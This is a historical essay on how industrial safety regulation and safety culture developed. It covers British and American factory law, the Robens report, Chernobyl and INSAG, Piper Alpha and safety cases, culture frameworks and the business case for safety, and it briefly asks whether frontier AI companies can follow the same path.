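# From reluctant compliance to safety culture: how industry changed in the late twentieth century, and whether AI companies can do the same

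## Safety by rule and penalty before the 1980s

Safety culture, a fairly recent idea, means the shared values, beliefs and working habits that decide how much weight an organisation gives to safety. For most of the industrial age, safety meant following rules set by the state. Inspectors checked compliance, and a company that broke a rule risked a fine. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, many companies in nuclear power, oil, chemicals and aviation began describing safety as part of how they did business rather than something inspectors forced on them. Researchers disagree about why. Some think companies discovered that accidents cost more than prevention. Others credit the law or pressure from rival companies in the same industry, and sceptics doubt that much changed apart from the talk. The disagreement now matters for frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI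 models, because they largely write their own safety policies.

### Rules, fines and the minimum

Prescriptive regulation tells a company which equipment or procedure it must use, such as a fence around a drive shaft or a set number of fire extinguishers. Its appeal is that anyone can check compliance. An inspector can see at once whether the fence is there, the owner knows what to buy, and a magistrate has something definite to rule on. In theory, fines motivate companies to comply, since a company that expects breaking a rule to cost more than following it should follow it. Under goal-setting regulation, the state instead sets the safety result it wants and leaves the company to choose and justify how to achieve it.

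Britain accumulated prescriptive law for well over a century. Sirrs's *Accidents and Apathy* dates the start to 1802, when Parliament acted on the working conditions of pauper apprentices in textile mills. A Factory Inspectorate followed in 1833, and the first real safety rule, a duty to fence dangerous machinery, came in 1844. American states started later. MacLaury's *The Job Safety Law of 1970* begins with Massachusetts, which passed the country's first factory inspection law in 1877 and required guards on belts, shafts and gears, protection on elevators and adequate fire exits. By 1890 nine states had provided for factory inspectors, but many were political appointees and some had no legal right to enter a workplace. States with strict laws also tended to lose industry to states with lax ones.

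In *Safety Management and Safety Culture*, Hudson draws on his experience with Shell and the oil industry to describe how prescriptive rules shaped safety audits. Each requirement could usually be traced to a particular accident, and the requirements grew over time. Auditors checked whether a site met them, for instance by counting its fire extinguishers to see if it had as many as the law demanded, and so checked only indirectly whether the site was safe.

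An audit like that suits reluctant compliance, which means doing what a safety rule requires, and no more, because of the penalty for not doing it. A press shop, for example, might fit the machine guard the law requires and keep it on, and so pass the audit. But nobody there records near misses, and new workers learn the job by watching the man beside them, because no regulation mentions either. Lord Robens, then chairman of Britain's National Coal Board, complained in 1970 that the law encouraged this kind of compliance. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) reports that he thought the law bred resentment among employers and kept their attention on its minimum requirements.

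Two years later a committee of inquiry under Robens reported how often accidents happened without a clear breach of the law. *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing* (Payne, 2018) reproduces the committee's report, which describes a survey from 1966 in which factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months. Only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents involved a clear breach of regulations. On these figures, full compliance would still have left about four-fifths of the accidents. The inspectors did not think extra regulations would have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

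The penalties were also weak. Neil Kinnock, then a young Labour MP, set them out in a Commons debate (Hansard, 1973). The maximum fine under the Factories Acts was £300, and the average fine in 1970 was £40. In 1971 there were 268,000 reported accidents and 1,330 prosecutions. At that average, fines came to roughly 20 pence per reported accident. This figure is a little unfair to the inspectors, since most accidents involved no breach of the rules. But even among those that did, there was perhaps one prosecution for every thirty or forty accidents.

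Inspectors seldom wanted to go to court. Sirrs describes a habit of "negotiated compliance", going back to the nineteenth century, in which they talked employers into obeying the law. They did this partly because there were too few inspectors and partly because they worried about losing industry's goodwill. The Chief Inspector, John Plumbe, argued in 1970 that if his staff enforced everything they could, industry would stop coming to them for advice and standards would drop.

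### Cut hands and explosions

Occupational safety means protecting workers from frequent, mostly individual injuries such as falls and cuts. For example, trench collapses killed an average of 16 British building workers a year in the decade before 1973, according to Kinnock. Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents such as explosions, toxic releases and meltdowns. The standard British example is Flixborough, where an explosion at Nypro's chemical plant in 1974 did so much damage that Hudson writes of a whole village blown away.

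Frequent injuries and rare disasters need different kinds of attention. A factory with forty cut hands a year can change something and see whether the number falls the next year. A chemical plant cannot learn about explosions this way, because it will probably have none until it has a catastrophic one. Writing a new rule after each accident is therefore tolerable for cut hands but terrible for explosions. Two years before Flixborough, Robens and his colleagues warned in their report that industry was storing explosive and flammable materials on a scale nobody had imagined ten years earlier, and that it would be irresponsible just to assume the improbable would not happen.

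The case of Dudgeons Wharf also showed how badly the old law coped with such hazards. The site had empty tanks that had once held myrcene oil. The local fire brigade gave advice on the demolition and then called in the Factory Inspectorate. The inspector could not tell whether the Factories Act or the construction regulations applied, so he referred the question to his superior. Two weeks later, while the question was still unresolved, there was an explosion. The committee complained that officials had to settle which law covered the tanks when they urgently needed to find whoever knew most about them, but it was careful not to blame the explosion on the legal confusion.

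Nearly all the statistics from this period count occupational injuries, so they are little help in judging how well anyone was preventing explosions.

### What an injury cost an American employer

Before the First World War, American states began passing workers' compensation laws, which raised the cost of accidents to employers more than fines did. Much of Aldrich's account in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* centers on these laws.

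Around 1900 accidents were, in his word, "cheap". An injured worker had to sue, and courts would usually deny the claim if the employer could show that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow employee had caused the injury, or that the worker was partly at fault himself. Surveys from the time found that in only about half of fatal cases did anyone recover anything, and the average payment was about half a year's pay. Companies chose their methods accordingly. American soft-coal mines killed 3.53 workers per thousand each year in 1900–1904, British mines 1.28. (Geology explains some of that. American coal lay near the surface and invited a quicker, more dangerous way of digging it.)

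Prescriptive law had one clear success in these years. Railroad men had to step between moving freight cars to couple them, and in 1893 Congress required automatic couplers and better brakes. Coupling deaths fell from 1.73 per thousand trainmen in 1889 to 0.78 in 1901. But conditions were very favorable, because one device removed a large danger and also raised productivity, so the railroads had started fitting it before Congress acted. The many railroad rules introduced after 1900 covered smaller risks, and Aldrich thinks that together they achieved little.

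Accidents then became more expensive for employers. A federal law of 1908 limited the defences railroads could use in court, and the cost to a railroad of a death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. States began to pass workers' compensation laws in 1910, and forty-four passed one between 1911 and 1921. Under these laws the employer paid a fixed rate for every injury, and nobody had to prove fault. Large firms responded by guarding machines, hiring engineers to run safety departments, putting workers on safety committees and founding the National Safety Council to pool what they learned. In the steel industry, injuries fell from 44.1 per million hours worked in 1910–1913 to 11.7 in 1937–1939.

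MacLaury, who was the US Labor Department's historian, thinks little of that was due to the compensation laws. In his view prevention was what they accomplished least, because insurance premiums were already so low that the discount for a good record did not repay serious spending on safety. The dates also fit poorly with Aldrich's account. U.S. Steel set up its safety committee in 1908, on orders from its president, Elbert Gary, to cut the accident rate as far as possible, and some of its subsidiaries had safety programmes from the 1890s. The "Safety First" movement, which spread from there to other industries, was therefore under way before the first state compensation law. Steel companies also had reputations to protect. "Making Steel and Killing Men", a magazine article by the journalist William Hard, estimated that a Chicago mill with 10,000 workers killed or seriously injured 1,200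 of them every year.

Aldrich concedes part of this. He finds that the laws had little effect on small companies, which paid much the same premium whatever their safety record. He also attributes part of the fall in injury rates to lower labour turnover and to electrification, which improved lighting and eliminated dangerous belts and shafts. I don't think a single cause explains the decline, but the cost of injuries probably kept large firms working on safety, which a few of them had begun to do for other reasons.

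Whichever historian is right, big American employers were already spending their own money on safety by the 1910s, at least partly because injuries cost them money.

By the 1960s this had become routine. *The safety job before OSHA arrived* (2016), an article in the trade magazine ISHN, calls safety in those years a do-it-yourself job, in which companies wrote and policed their own standards if they cared to. Dow Chemical had a director who coordinated safety programmes at 32 sites. At Buckeye Steel Castings in Ohio, the safety director made sure the machine guards matched a state bulletin, and promoted safety with posters, films and slips in pay packets.

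Much safety work consisted of getting workers to obey. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Global Concept* (2019), by Sidney Dekker, traces this to Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" of the 1910s, in which managers worked out the one best way to do a task and workers followed it. In the 1930s H. W. Heinrich, who worked in insurance, claimed that workers' unsafe acts caused 88% of industrial accidents. According to Dekker, later research has repeatedly shown this figure to be false, but it shaped safety practice for decades.

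### The American answer: a federal rulebook

Injuries rose again despite company programmes. In American manufacturing, the rate increased from 12.0 per million hours in 1960 to 15.2 in 1970. Aldrich attributes this to the economic boom. The political pressure reached Congress.

In 1960 the Labor Department made a set of safety standards compulsory for government contractors without holding hearings. The National Safety Council deplored the standards' rigidity, and at hearings in 1964 companies argued that they weakened voluntary safety efforts. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a general safety law, citing more than 14,000 deaths and 2.2 million injuries at work each year. The US Chamber of Commerce fought the bill, and it never came to a vote. A year later the Chamber backed Richard Nixon's version, which gave authority to an independent board instead of the Labor Department. According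 to MacLaury, business had by then accepted that some law was inevitable.

Nixon signed the Occupational Safety and Health Act on 29 December 1970. It let the federal government set and enforce standards for most of the country's workers through a new agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA needed rules quickly and took many from existing standards. According to *A Short History of Private and Public Activities*, it adopted as regulations the voluntary health and safety standards that the American National Standards Institute, a private body, already had in early 1971.

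### The British answer: less law

Britain faced a similar rise and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The historian Esbester puts the number of people killed or hurt at work at 450,000 for 1961 and 513,000 for 1969, and in May 1970 the government asked Robens to review the whole system. He was a controversial choice because he had been running the Coal Board in 1966, when one of its waste tips slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people. He had wrongly blamed the disaster on springs that he said nobody had known about.

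The central claim of the 1972 Robens report was that there was too much law. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations covered British workplaces, yet some five million workers had no protection. Some of the rules were outdated, such as the Felt Hats Manufacture Regulations of 1902 and a set governing a way of making lead compounds that nobody used any more.

The committee's deeper argument was that the main cause of accidents was apathy. It held that serious accidents are so rare in any one person's experience that people do not become careful on their own. Detailed law made this worse, in its view, by teaching managers and workers to think of safety as somebody else's job. The state wrote the rules, inspectors checked them, and nobody took responsibility for whatever the rules left out. More inspectors could not fix this, because there were hundreds of thousands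 of workplaces to visit. The committee concluded that the main responsibility had to lie with "those who create the risks and those who work with them", and above all with directors, because everyone below them follows their example. One firm it visited had an active board, safety audits and a bonus for new workers who passed a safety test, and its accident rate was about a fifth of the industry's.

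The committee still saw a need for penalties. It wanted inspectors to issue notices that ordered improvements or stopped dangerous work, and to reserve prosecution for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences. It also thought existing fines were far too small to trouble a large firm. Decades later Payne, a lawyer, quoted its passage on fines when he argued for criminal penalties for wage theft in Queensland.

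Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in July 1974. As Sirrs explains, the Act set goals, gave employers much freedom in how to meet them, and extended protection to virtually everyone at work. Employers and unions got seats on a new Health and Safety Commission, and a single Health and Safety Executive took over inspections.

### Whose interest is safety?

Kinnock thought Robens had cause and effect backwards. He told the Commons that blaming apathy on the law was like saying that the crutch had made the cripple. In his view, employers were apathetic because guards and supervision cost money and slowed the work, while fines were trivial and insurance paid the victim. The spread of joint safety committees of workers and managers was good evidence for his view. Only 8% of workplaces had them, but that was four times the figure for 1965, and he attributed the rise to government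 threats to make them compulsory.

Other critics went for the assumption underneath. Robens took it that employers and workers both want fewer accidents and mainly need to cooperate. Patrick Kinnersly, whom Sirrs quotes, called this "a dangerous myth". The employer pays for the guard and for the lost output, while the worker pays with the finger, so they will not agree on how much guarding is enough. The trade unions had asked the committee for more inspectors and higher fines, and Ashton relays Sirrs's finding that it dismissed the idea quickly. (The unions still joined employers in pressing for the report to become law.)

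Workers' interests were also mixed. American miners were paid by the ton and often put output before safety. Kinnock remembered a workmate explaining that the loss of a little finger had paid for a family holiday in Italy.

The charge that Robens blamed the victims is weaker, because the committee held managers at least as responsible as workers. The committee's weakest claim is that law causes apathy, which it supported mostly with impressions gathered during the inquiry. Kinnock's remedy, tougher enforcement of the old rules, is also flawed, because it could not have prevented the four-fifths of building-site accidents in which no rule was broken. A broad duty to keep people safe can help prevent some of those, since it lets an inspector act on poor training or a dangerous working habit that no regulation specifically mentions.

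The sociologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte have since argued, however, that the Robens model collapses if budget cuts stop the regulator from enforcing the law. Kinnock had already raised the problem of enforcement in 1973, when just over 1,000 inspectors covered 1¼ million establishments. He wanted four or five times as many. According to Hansard, the minister, Dudley Smith, replied that the number of factory inspectors had grown by more than half in ten years, and that the new commission could make the case for more once it started work.

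## How the idea of a safety culture arose

Robens blamed accidents on apathy but had no way to measure it. In 1980 the Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar published a way to measure it. He gave employees of 20 Israeli factories a 40-item questionnaire about how much safe conduct mattered at work and averaged the answers for each factory. He called the result the factory's safety climate, meaning the priority that employees surveyed at a given time say their organisation gives to safety.

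Zohar took the word "climate" from psychologists who studied how people respond to the way an organisation treats them. According to the National Academies' *Improving Safety Culture in Public Transportation* (2015), this work goes back to a 1939 study of boys' groups by Kurt Lewin and his colleagues. In the 1950s Chris Argyris argued that industry treated employees like children and got childish behaviour in return. Zohar applied the same thinking to safety, defining safety climate as a "molar and unified set of cognitions", a phrase that Griffin and Curcuruto quote in their review of the field. "Molar" means that workers judge the workplace as a whole rather than single details such as a loose guard, and "unified" means that they broadly agree. Zohar did find agreement, which mattered because an average of sharply divided views would not have described what any worker thought.

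Factories with a better climate also had safety programmes that inspectors rated more highly, and workers' perceptions of management were among the strongest influences on the score. The National Academies add that these factories had fewer accidents, and that later studies in other industries generally found a similar link. But twenty factories is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't show whether climate affected the accident rate or the reverse. Workers in a factory with few accidents may conclude that its managers care about safety. A low injury rate is also a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

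### Chernobyl and the nuclear definition

The term "safety culture" came out of a process safety disaster at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. In the early hours of 26 April 1986, during a routine shutdown of Unit 4, operators were testing whether a turbine that had lost its steam could supply enough electricity as it spun down to bridge the gap until the diesel generators started. Electrical specialists had drawn up the procedure, and the station staff went ahead without formal approval from the plant's safety group.

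The operators let the reactor's power fall too far and could raise it only to 200 megawatts, although the rules forbade continuous running below 700. They withdrew most of the control rods to hold it there, and disabled automatic shutdowns that might have interrupted the test. The plant's computer then showed that too few rods remained in reserve, which required an immediate shutdown, but the operators started the test. Soviet experts later calculated that power reached a hundred times its normal maximum within four seconds. Explosions destroyed the reactor, 31 plant workers and firefighters died, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people.

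Soviet experts explained all this at a meeting in Vienna that August. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), then spent a week writing up the lessons. In the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), the group traced the root cause to the "human element", though it acknowledged that features of the reactor had amplified the operators' errors. It later reviewed its conclusions about the causes. The group recommended more realistic training, audits to prevent complacency, and constant awareness that any departure from procedure might be dangerous. It also wrote that plants must supplement their formal procedures with a "nuclear safety culture", used together with disciplinary measures.

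In 1988 INSAG made safety culture a basic principle of nuclear management without saying what it meant by the term. Readers asked for a clearer account and a way to tell whether a plant had one. INSAG replied in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4. The report defined safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" by which safety issues at a nuclear plant, "as an overriding priority", get "the attention warranted by their significance".

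In INSAG's definition, "characteristics" are things an outsider can check, such as who reports to whom, or whether a large company has an internal safety unit with access to senior management. "Attitudes" are what people bring to the job, such as a willingness to ask awkward questions. The phrase "organizations and individuals" divides responsibility between managers, who build the framework, and staff at every level, who have to respond to it. INSAG listed questions for operators to ask before any job that affects safety, including "What can go wrong?" and "Do I need any assistance?"

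"Overriding priority" means that safety comes first when it conflicts with output or a deadline. INSAG wanted operating companies to say so in a written policy, and not to base bonuses on production alone. The last part of the definition means that an issue should get as much attention as its importance to safety warrants. A stuck control rod needs more attention than a dripping tap, so staff have to judge what matters. The staff at Chernobyl misjudged the test they were running, and INSAG thought they paid so little attention to its safety because they took it for a purely electrical matter.

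By this definition, a careless plant has no safety culture. In 1993 Britain's Health and Safety Commission defined the term more neutrally, in wording the National Academies reproduce, as the mix of values, attitudes, competencies and habits that determines an organisation's commitment to safety. In this sense every organisation has a safety culture, though some have a bad one. The neutral definition is more useful for history because it lets us ask how a bad culture became a better one.

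INSAG had changed its approach to mistakes since 1986. It now wanted managers to treat errors mainly as something to learn from, and to encourage people to report their own. Managers were to reserve discipline for repeated failings or gross negligence, and never to use it in a way that taught people to hide mistakes.

The group also warned that good practices were not enough if people followed them mechanically. It expected every manager who read the definition to answer, "But this is what we do already", so it listed visible signs of a good culture, such as whether staff follow the procedure even when they know a quicker way, whether they report errors that had no apparent consequences, and how many maintenance orders are outstanding. A company that knows the list can work on the signs without changing attitudes, but INSAG meant the questions for self-examination, so a plant that fakes its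 answers mostly deceives itself. Seven years later the IAEA (1998) admitted that the definition was well known but that guidance on putting it into practice had not spread widely enough.

### Piper Alpha and the living safety case

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a large North Sea oil platform run by the American company Occidental. The disaster killed 167 people, according to the HSE, Britain's safety regulator. (Hudson's paper misdates it to 1987.) The government ordered a public inquiry under a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, which lasted 13 months. Cullen made 106 recommendations, and government and industry accepted all of them, according to FABIG, a technical group that works on fires and explosions.

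The initial failure was mundane. The platform used permits to work, written authorisations that should show everyone what maintenance is under way and which equipment is out of use. Cullen explains in The Chemical Engineer that the men on duty did not know the current situation, because information had not passed between shifts and the permit procedure was deficient. Nine months earlier a rigger had died for similar reasons. The night shift had improvised during a lifting job without getting an additional permit, and the day shift had not told the night shift enough. A board of inquiry investigated his death but did not examine the quality of handovers, and the changes that followed did not last.

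At a 2018 conference reported by The Press and Journal, Cullen said managers had also been warned that a big fire would be "almost impossible to fight". They had still rejected as impractical both fireproofing for the platform's structure and subsea valves to isolate the platform from its pipelines. Cullen called their approach to safety "dangerously superficial".

All of this happened despite regulation and inspection. Barrell (1992) describes several sets of regulations under an Act of 1971, which covered operational safety, emergency procedures and the construction of platforms. According to Hansard (1990), the government told the Commons that the Department of Energy had regularly inspected Piper Alpha, found deficiencies and successfully prosecuted Occidental over some of them. But Cullen thought the system put too little emphasis on auditing how the company managed safety. An inspector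 checking fire extinguishers is unlikely to see a bad handover, which happens in a few minutes at the end of a shift. Another rule about paperwork would probably not have helped, because the platform already had a permit system and people were working around it.

Cullen therefore wanted the law to set goals and make each operator show how it would meet them. Each operator would need a safety management system, the written arrangements by which a company sets its safety aims, assigns responsibility for them, checks the results and corrects what is wrong. He modelled this on the general standards that companies already used for managing quality. The operator would also have to write a safety case, a documented argument, open to challenge by a regulator, that its operation was acceptably safe. The safety case had to show that the management system existed and worked. The HSE dates the resulting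 regulations to November 1992, and they took effect on 31 May 1993.

Most of these elements were older than Piper Alpha. Goal-setting came from Robens. Norway's offshore regulator had also adopted it, influenced by a blow-out in 1977 and the loss of the Alexander L. Kielland rig in 1980, which killed 123 people. Safety cases went back to Flixborough and to the 1976 disaster at Seveso in Italy, but according to Hudson, companies had tended to write them once and leave them on a shelf. Cullen wanted companies to keep using them and the regulator to keep reviewing them.

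Shell's method shows what such a case involves. Staff begin by identifying the hazards of a site, using a register that ranges from gas releases to attacks by hippopotamuses. They then place each hazard on a grid according to its worst likely result, from no injury to several deaths, and how often such a thing has happened, from "never heard of in industry" to several times a year at one location. For each serious hazard, they work out what could release it and put barriers in the way, such as an alarm, a stronger pipe or a better procedure. Finally, they assume that the barriers will fail and plan how to contain the damage. Hudson thought it dangerous to argue, as some people did, that good management made this last step unnecessary. Piper Alpha is a good reason to agree with him, since its managers had not accepted that a catastrophic fire would happen.

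Companies feared that safety cases would require too much paperwork. Shell's British managers expected to need an enormously detailed one, but head office wanted a short one and eventually got its way. A good safety case turned out to be quite short, and too much detail could even hide the gaps.

A safety case requires the company, which knows the plant best, to show that the plant is safe. But the company may write a convincing document while its workers keep improvising. A regulator can detect this only if its staff have the time and expertise to challenge the document. Hudson regards a management system as necessary but not sufficient, because people can carry it out mechanically, as INSAG had warned they could with procedures.

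### What a good safety culture contains

In 1997 the psychologist James Reason described five features of a good safety culture, which Hudson adopts. In an informed culture, the people who run a system have up-to-date knowledge of its human, organisational and technical dangers. This requires a reporting culture, in which workers willingly report errors and near misses. They will do so only in a just culture, where they trust that an honest report won't be held against them. In a flexible culture, the usual hierarchy can give way to a flatter one, so that during a gas leak, for example, the technician who knows the valve can direct people senior to him. In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from the information it receives and makes large changes when it needs to, whereas Occidental learned little from the report it had on the rigger's death.

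The just culture is the hardest of these to define. Hudson describes it as one of "no blame" but adds that it needs a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and somebody who crosses that line presumably does get blamed. INSAG's rule, which reserves punishment for gross or repeated failings, is easier to apply, but some cases are still difficult. If everyone on a platform skips a certain permit and the foreman knows it, the worker who skips it on the day of the accident has broken the rules, but disciplining him alone would mostly teach the others to keep quiet.

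Researchers also disagree about whether managers can build a culture. Reason thought they could engineer one by identifying and assembling its components. INSAG took a position close to Reason's, holding that the practices managers introduce shape the attitudes of their staff. Barry Turner and his colleagues had objected in 1989 that a culture is not a "simple thing that can be bolted onto an organization". If Reason is right, a company can copy the practices of a safer one and expect the benefits, whereas on Turner's view it may get only the practices. The question is hard to test because, as the National Academies report, there is no agreement on the definition of safety culture, or even on its main components.

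The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how they handle information. In a pathological organisation, people hide information, cover up failures and punish those who report bad news. In a bureaucratic one, they tolerate people who report bad news but may ignore the report, and each department looks after its own responsibilities. In a generative one, they seek out information, train people to report it, share responsibilities and treat a failure as a reason to inquire. Westrum's scheme explains why bad news can fail to reach the top even of a company with plenty of rules. A bureaucratic company may have a form for every hazard and still fail to deal with one that falls between two departments.

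### One near miss at five companies

Hudson and his colleagues expanded Westrum's three types into a five-stage ladder for the oil and gas industry. They renamed the bureaucratic stage "calculative" and added a reactive stage below it and a proactive one above. Suppose a sling slips while a crane on a platform is moving a heavy pump, and the pump lands a metre from a pipe full of high-pressure gas. Nobody is hurt.

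At a pathological company, the only worry is getting caught. The foreman tells the crew to pick up the pump and say nothing, and they know that anyone who talks to an inspector may not get another contract.

A reactive company does a lot about safety after an accident, but this wasn't an accident, so it does very little. A manager may shout at the crane driver. According to Hudson, senior managers at this stage blame accidents on their employees' stupidity, inattention or even wilfulness.

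At a calculative company, the crew fills in a form. A safety officer enters it in a database, notes that the fall could have killed several people, and orders an inspection of every sling on the platform by the end of the month. Somebody inspects the slings and closes the case. This is useful, and many companies never get this far. But nobody asks why the crane was carrying loads over a live gas pipe, because the form has no place to record the answer.

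The supervisor at a proactive company asks whether any other lifts pass over live pipes. He and the crew walk round the deck and find four. They reroute two and arrange to shut off the gas during the other two. Managers give them time to do this, although none of the four lifts has gone wrong yet.

Hudson's motto for the generative stage is that safety is "how we do business round here". A generative company might never have had the near miss, since the crane driver would probably have refused to lift over the pipe and nobody would have thought this odd. If a pump did fall, the driver would report it within the hour, the crew would change the lifts themselves, and other platforms would soon hear about it. The engineers would put the pipe somewhere else on the next platform. Managers would be bothered that they hadn't seen the accident coming, a state of mind Hudson calls "chronic unease".

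Hudson thinks that companies have to go through the stages in order, because a proactive company still relies on the databases and procedures of the calculative stage. This is a sensible argument, but he doesn't check it by following a group of companies through the stages. Real companies also don't fit the stages neatly. One could easily be calculative about its own staff and pathological about its contractors.

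He claims that legislation usually starts the climb, although an organisation can start by itself. Later, he says, regulation no longer drives the best organisations. They go beyond compliance, taking safety measures that no rule requires, because their people have come to want them.

If both claims are true, regulators have to treat companies differently. Pathological ones need old-fashioned legal control and threats, while advanced ones need support and an occasional reminder of their own standards. Hudson thinks regulators can hold the best companies back, because the law may require specialist safety staff and extensive systems that these companies have outgrown. He notes that some regulators audit advanced companies less often.

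Under that last policy, a company can get fewer audits by looking advanced, so it has a reason to look more advanced than it is, and a regulator will find it much harder to judge a culture than to count fire extinguishers. The second claim also doesn't establish what would happen without the law. A company may do far more than any rule requires and still depend on the rules, for instance because they stop careless rivals from undercutting it.

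### Culture, climate and the written system

A safety culture lies in people's working habits, though it is easily confused with a good survey result or a thick manual. Auditors can check a manual more easily than the habits of the people who use it. Those habits also change more slowly than safety climate, which surveys measure. A round of redundancies might lower a plant's survey scores within weeks while its operators went on checking valves as before. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, compares climate to a person's mood and culture to personality.

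Sharon Clarke and others have questioned the distinction between culture and climate, arguing that researchers attached the new idea of culture to an existing literature on climate and that little theory separates the two. Hudson keeps the distinction but would have preferred to call culture "climate" and the changeable perceptions that Zohar measured "weather".

European air traffic control was rather late to distinguish a safety management system from a safety culture. After the Kegworth air crash in 1989, aviation still expected training, good design and standard procedures to be enough. The EUROCONTROL paper argues that a runway collision in Milan in 2001 and a mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 exposed the limits of safety management systems, which provided the necessary competence but could not motivate people to use it well. EUROCONTROL and two universities developed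 a safety culture questionnaire, which now has 48 questions. They tried it with four air traffic providers and began using it across Europe in 2005. Thirty-three countries have since taken part.

EUROCONTROL's safety culture questionnaire mainly measures safety climate rather than culture, because it records what staff think at one moment. EUROCONTROL partly makes up for this with confidential workshops, in which staff explain their answers. For instance, if many controllers say they would hesitate to report a mistake, a workshop can reveal whether a manager punished somebody who reported one last year.

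When the IAEA (2002) returned to the subject, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, wrote that safety culture had been vital to discussions of safety in many industries for a decade. It is harder to establish why companies adopted the idea. They may have found that safety paid, as Hudson believes it does, or laws and inspectors may have left them little choice. Companies in the same industry may have policed one another because an accident at one threatened them all, as Three Mile Island did in nuclear power and Bhopal in chemicals. Companies may also have changed how they talked about safety more than what they did about it.

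## The view that safety became the company's own interest

The simplest explanation for the change is that accidents cost companies more than preventing them would have, and managers eventually noticed. On this view, spending money on safety is an investment like buying a more efficient boiler. Hudson places this idea at the calculative stage of his ladder, where managers run a cost-benefit analysis, find that incidents cost money, and realise that a reputation for carelessness can also hurt profits.

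The argument is strongest when it includes costs that no insurer pays. Suppose a forklift driver hits a warehouse rack and sprains his wrist. An insurer may pay his claim, but the company still pays for the ruined stock, the bent rack, the overtime for whoever covers his shifts and the afternoon a supervisor spends on paperwork. These costs fall on different budgets, so usually nobody adds them up. According to the argument, a company that did would find that preventing accidents costs less than having them.

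### Adding up the costs at five workplaces

In 1993 the HSE published a study that added up the costs of accidents. According to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, the HSE worked with five organisations to record their accidents and the cost of each. Recording lasted 18 weeks at a building site and about 13 weeks at the others. The HSE counted accidents that damaged property as well as those that hurt people, and scaled the losses up to a full year.

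| Workplace | Accidents recorded | Loss per year | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building site | 3,626 | £700,000 | 8.5% of the tender price |
| Creamery | 926 | £975,336 | 1.4% of operating costs |
| Transport company | 296 | £195,712 | 37% of profits |
| North Sea oil platform | 299 | £3.76 million | 14.2% of potential output |
| Hospital | 1,232 | £397,140 | 5% of running costs |

The platform was losing as much as it would have by shutting down one day a week, and its owner thought this was typical. All five had safety records at least as good as average. None had a death, a prosecution, a large claim or a major loss while the HSE was counting, so the figures leave out the most expensive kinds of accident.

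The best-known result is that uninsured costs were between 8 and 36 times what the organisations paid in insurance premiums. An organisation with a premium of £10,000 would therefore have lost another £80,000 to £360,000 that no insurer covered. Safety advisers still use figures like this, though not always carefully. *The Cost of Accidents and Ill-health*, from the British safety charity RoSPA, puts uninsured losses at ten times premiums, while the trade magazine SHP repeats a suggestion that companies lose £10 for every £1 that insurance pays out. The 1993 ratio was about premiums, which differ from payouts because a company pays its premium even in a year without accidents.

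Few of the accidents the study counted hurt anyone. At the building site, 3,570 of the 3,626 accidents damaged property, and only 56 caused injuries, all minor. On the oil platform, ten of the 299 accidents led to first aid or to more than three days off work. A company could save money by dropping fewer pallets of tiles without making anyone less likely to fall off a scaffold. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational health and safety, says that in some industries the most expensive damage typically happens in circumstances that don't injure people, and that the methods for preventing damage and injury have little in common. The HSE's figures are therefore better evidence for careful work in general than for spending on safety.

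A manager also can't decide which safety measures to buy from the size of a loss alone. Barrett (2003), in *Is a safer organisation a more profitable*, objects that statistics like these are based on the assumption that safety is free. The transport company's accidents cost it over a third of its profits, but before acting it would need to know how much of that loss a particular measure would prevent and what the measure would cost.

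### A safety programme that pays

If a factory has 20 injuries a year and each costs the company $50,000, injuries cost it $1 million a year. A safety programme that cost $400,000 a year and halved the number of injuries would save the company $500,000 a year, leaving it $100,000 ahead.

Whether the programme pays for itself depends heavily on how much of the cost of an injury the company bears. It breaks even if each injury costs the company $40,000. If an injury cost $50,000 in total but the company paid only a fifth of that, the programme would cost the company $400,000 and save it $100,000.

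British employers pay roughly a fifth of the cost of work-related injuries and new cases of illness. NatWest Mentor's *Average cost of workplace accidents* reproduces HSE estimates for 2023/24, which put the total at £22.9 billion. Individuals bore £13.4 billion of this, the government £5.2 billion and employers £4.3 billion. RoSPA describes the whole £22.9 billion as a cost to employers, which makes the business case for safety look about five times better than it is. The one-fifth figure does understate employers' share of the actual bills a little, because the HSE total also includes a value for people's lost quality of life. But an employer deciding whether to buy a machine guard to save money would count neither that value nor the bills other people pay.

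The same calculation also implies a point at which the company should stop spending more on safety. Suppose it could buy a second programme, for the same $400,000, that halved the remaining ten injuries. The programme would save only $250,000, so a company interested only in money would accept ten injuries a year. Yet DuPont and Alcoa, the companies that advocates of the business case cite most often, both adopted a goal of zero injuries.

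### Living next to the gunpowder

DuPont started as a gunpowder maker in 1802. Klein's *Two Centuries of Process Safety at DuPont* describes how its founder, E. I. du Pont, laid out the first mills beside the Brandywine River in Delaware. Each mill had three thick granite walls and a light roof, and its fourth side faced the river, so that an explosion would go out over the water instead of into the next building. A notice forbade employees to enter a new or rebuilt mill until a senior manager had operated it himself.

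Du Pont lived on the site with his wife and seven children, and he planned a house with a view of the whole plant. At least one explosion badly damaged the house and injured his wife. Several members of the family died of work-related causes. In 1818 an explosion killed 34 people, and the company changed how it built its mills. When another mill blew up two years later, nobody was hurt and the damage did not spread.

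The man who decided how thick the walls should be had a direct personal interest in safety, because he slept near them and owned the property that would be damaged if they failed. Very few modern executives live close enough to their own plants to be hurt in an accident there.

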